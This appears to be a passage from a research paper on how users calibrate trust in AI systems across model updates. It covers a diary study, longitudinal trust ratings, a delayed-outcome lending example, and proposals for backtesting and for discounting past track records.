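There is little field evidence on these problems. In a two-week diary study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification site that a new model was available, without saying how it differed, and let them switch between the two. The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Left to guess how the models worked, they formed conflicting theories. One thought the old model focused on soldiers' caps, and another suspected that the new one could read text.

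Longer studies have mostly tracked opinions. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale between the first and second waves, then stayed at 4.9. Without a measure of how accurate the AI was for them, we can't tell whether the rise reflects calibration or growing overreliance. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI over time while recognizing its imperfections. Neither result shows what happens to reliance after a model is replaced. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust after an update made performance worse.

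Frequent replacement is a bigger problem when outcomes arrive late. If a loan takes six months to default and the bank's supplier replaces the AI every three months, every default the loan officer sees is on a loan assessed by a model no longer in use. The officer could learn a lot about the old models and apply it to one that makes different mistakes.

A bank could avoid some of this by running each new model on past applications with known results before introducing it. Suppose the old model was right on 900 of 1,000 applications and the new one is right on 930, because it corrects 70 of the old model's errors but makes 40 new ones. The officer most needs to see those 40, grouped by type of applicant. The past applications must not be ones the developer used to train the new model, or its record will look too good. This test also leaves out applicants the bank rejected, because nobody knows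 their results.

An announcement could also include how much weight users should give the old record. If the user in the earlier example treated the AI's 200 past cases as worth only 10, they would still start at 90%, but 20 cases with the 60% accurate model would lower their estimate to 70% instead of 87%. They would stop deferring to it after about 10 cases on average, compared with 200. But their estimate would be noisier after every update, including those that changed nothing important.
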